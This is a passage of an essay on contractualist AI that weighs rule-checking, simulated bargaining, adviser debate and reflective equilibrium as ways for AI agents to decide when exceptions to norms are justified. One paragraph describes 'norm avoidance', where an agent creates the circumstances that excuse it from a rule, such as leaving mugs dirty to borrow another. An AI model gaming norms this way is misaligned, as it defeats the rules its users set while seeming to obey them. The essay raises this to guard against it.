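Levine and colleagues propose giving an AI system several of these methods and letting it choose between them. A supervising program could check each planned action against simple rules, which takes little computation. Examples from training could serve as precedents. For harder cases the system could simulate a bargain, and for new and important ones it could consult the people affected, perhaps through a citizens' assembly. In an experiment with a language model, they compared rule-based thinking with simulated bargaining and found that a simple prompt could encourage the model to trade effort against accuracy. They also report that universalisation has helped AI agents cooperate in some shared-resource problems.

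A prompt can get a model to imagine a negotiation, but simulated bargaining relies heavily on theory of mind. A model that misjudges what the owner knows or wants will invent an agreement he would not have made. It may then break a rule more confidently than if it had not thought about him at all.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) has artificial advisers argue over when to make exceptions to norms. Each adviser represents someone with a stake in the decision and gives reasons why a norm does or doesn't apply in the circumstances. The agent then learns from their verdict as well as from the reward for its task. Because the arguments are explicit, people can inspect why the agent made an exception.

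Alcaraz also warns of norm avoidance, in which an agent exploits the norms, for example by creating the circumstances that excuse it from following them. In the kitchen, such an agent might leave all the white mugs dirty so that it could borrow the blue one. Alcaraz proposes ways to prevent this in reinforcement learning. Any agent that can make exceptions has the same problem, including one that simulates agreements, unless it also checks whether people would accept how the emergency arose.

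### Who is in the bargain?

Bargaining theory does not specify who should take part. When parents decide who will collect the children from school, the children might deserve a say, and a country's decisions about carbon emissions affect people everywhere. Levine and colleagues leave this question to future research. It matters more for simulated bargaining than for real bargaining, because someone left out of a simulation can't object. The newcomer might imagine the owner's answer perfectly but forget the colleague who will use the mug next. Kanwal and colleagues show why an agent may have to limit the number of parties it considers, but the difficulty of considering more people is no reason to think they don't matter.

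Infants pose a harder problem because they have nothing to bargain with. Levine and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't explain why parents feel bound to care for their children, and attribute that sense of duty to evolution. They suggest several reasons why people might also care about strangers who can offer them nothing. People may extend their usual habits, as when a shopkeeper is polite to a tourist who will never return. Being kind to the powerless may also show others that a person would make a good partner. These are plausible explanations of human behaviour, but they treat concern for the powerless as a side effect of bargaining or a way to attract partners. A builder who wanted an AI system to protect infants or animals would have to require it directly. In the AI proposal, Levine and colleagues suggest giving everyone's welfare equal weight as a reasonable default, which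 would at least cover infants.

Unequal power affects the bargain even when everyone can take part. A worker with no other options may accept very low pay in terrible conditions, and the Nash solution predicts such a deal because both sides do better than they would without it. People's judgments partly follow the same pattern. In five experiments, Le Pargneux and Fiery Cushman used stories such as two colleagues sharing a taxi and deciding who gets out first. Participants' judgments of what was appropriate favoured whoever had more bargaining power. These results support the theory as an account of human psychology, but they are a reason for caution about building it into machines.

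One reply is to bargain over general rules instead of single cases. The owner could demand a favour worth 3.25 points from a colleague who was already ill, but not from colleagues who were all equally likely to fall ill next. John Rawls extended this idea by imagining people who choose principles without knowing their own place in society. This removes the advantage of power, but it builds equality into the conditions of the bargain, so someone who rejects that equality will not be persuaded by the resulting agreement. David Gauthier instead grounded morality in agreements between self-interested people who know their positions.

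### From description to justification

Even a perfect account of how people judge exceptions would not show that their judgments are right. In the most detailed fishing experiment, more than half the participants accepted John's use of the hook regardless of how many others wanted to use one, but their agreement doesn't establish whether he should use it. *Computational ethics*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, proposes connecting how people judge with how they should judge through reflective equilibrium, a method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together.

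One example is an algorithm that matches donated kidneys to patients. Its designers might give priority to healthier patients, which seems reasonable at first. Tests might then show that this puts poorer patients at a disadvantage, because they more often have other illnesses. The designers can revise the principle and test it again until it agrees with people's considered judgments. This process can expose mistakes in both the principle and the judgments, but the outcome still depends on whose judgments the designers consult. If everyone in a community accepted the neglect of some of its members, the community could arrive at coherent principles that allowed it to continue.

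Levine and colleagues also make a moral argument for contractualist AI, that a fair agreement prevents one group from imposing its values on everyone else. This argument doesn't depend on how most people think, but knowing how people think is still useful because they will find it easier to predict and challenge an agent's exceptions to rules if it makes them on grounds they recognise.
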